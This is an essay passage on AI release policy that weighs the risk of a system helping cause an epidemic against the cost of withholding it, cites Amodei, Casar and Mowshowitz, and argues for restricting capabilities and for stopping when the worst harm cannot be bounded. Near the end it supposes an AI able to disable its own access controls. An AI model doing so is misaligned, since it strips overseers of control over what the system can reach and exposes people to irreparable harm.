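Some people think no release condition is good enough for the most powerful systems. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that US Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's proposals by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". This view has some support, because a clean record can't rule out a rare catastrophe. If one catastrophe is unacceptable and the developer can't show that its chance is tiny, even the first stage exposes people to a risk that nobody has justified.

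The usual reply is that refusing to start also rests on an unmeasured estimate. Suppose a system might help someone cause an epidemic that kills a million people, and that withholding it would delay medical research enough that 1,000 people die. Withholding it saves lives on average if the chance of the epidemic is above 1 in 1,000. If informed people's estimates of that chance range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected deaths from release range from 100 to 10,000, so the calculation can't show which choice would save more lives. The estimate of 1,000 deaths from delay is no better established than the chance of an epidemic.

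Amodei adds that if democratic countries stop, authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks this is a fairly weak objection to a pause, because the United States has a large enough lead and good enough ways to slow China down.

The reply is correct, but withholding a system is easier to undo than releasing it. A developer that withholds a system can release it later if the evidence improves, although that won't bring back the people who died waiting. If it releases the system and an epidemic results, withdrawing the system won't undo the harm. The burden of proof should therefore fall on whoever wants to widen access, and should be heavier when the worst outcome is permanent.

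Developers often have a third choice, which is to restrict what a system can do or access. If a developer can remove a model's ability to help with dangerous biology, or keep an agent away from systems where it could do irreparable damage, people can have most of the benefits without exposure to that particular catastrophe. The developer still has to test whether the restriction holds. But the claim that a restriction holds is narrower than a general estimate of catastrophe, and a single failed test can refute it before release.

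Some systems can't be restricted this way. If an AI could disable its own access controls, or a single answer could give an attacker everything needed for an epidemic, even a small stage would have no dependable upper limit on harm. A developer that can't limit the harm in some other way should not begin the stage. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out. Being unable to limit the worst harm would be a clear reason to stop, and a developer can check for that without waiting for an accident.
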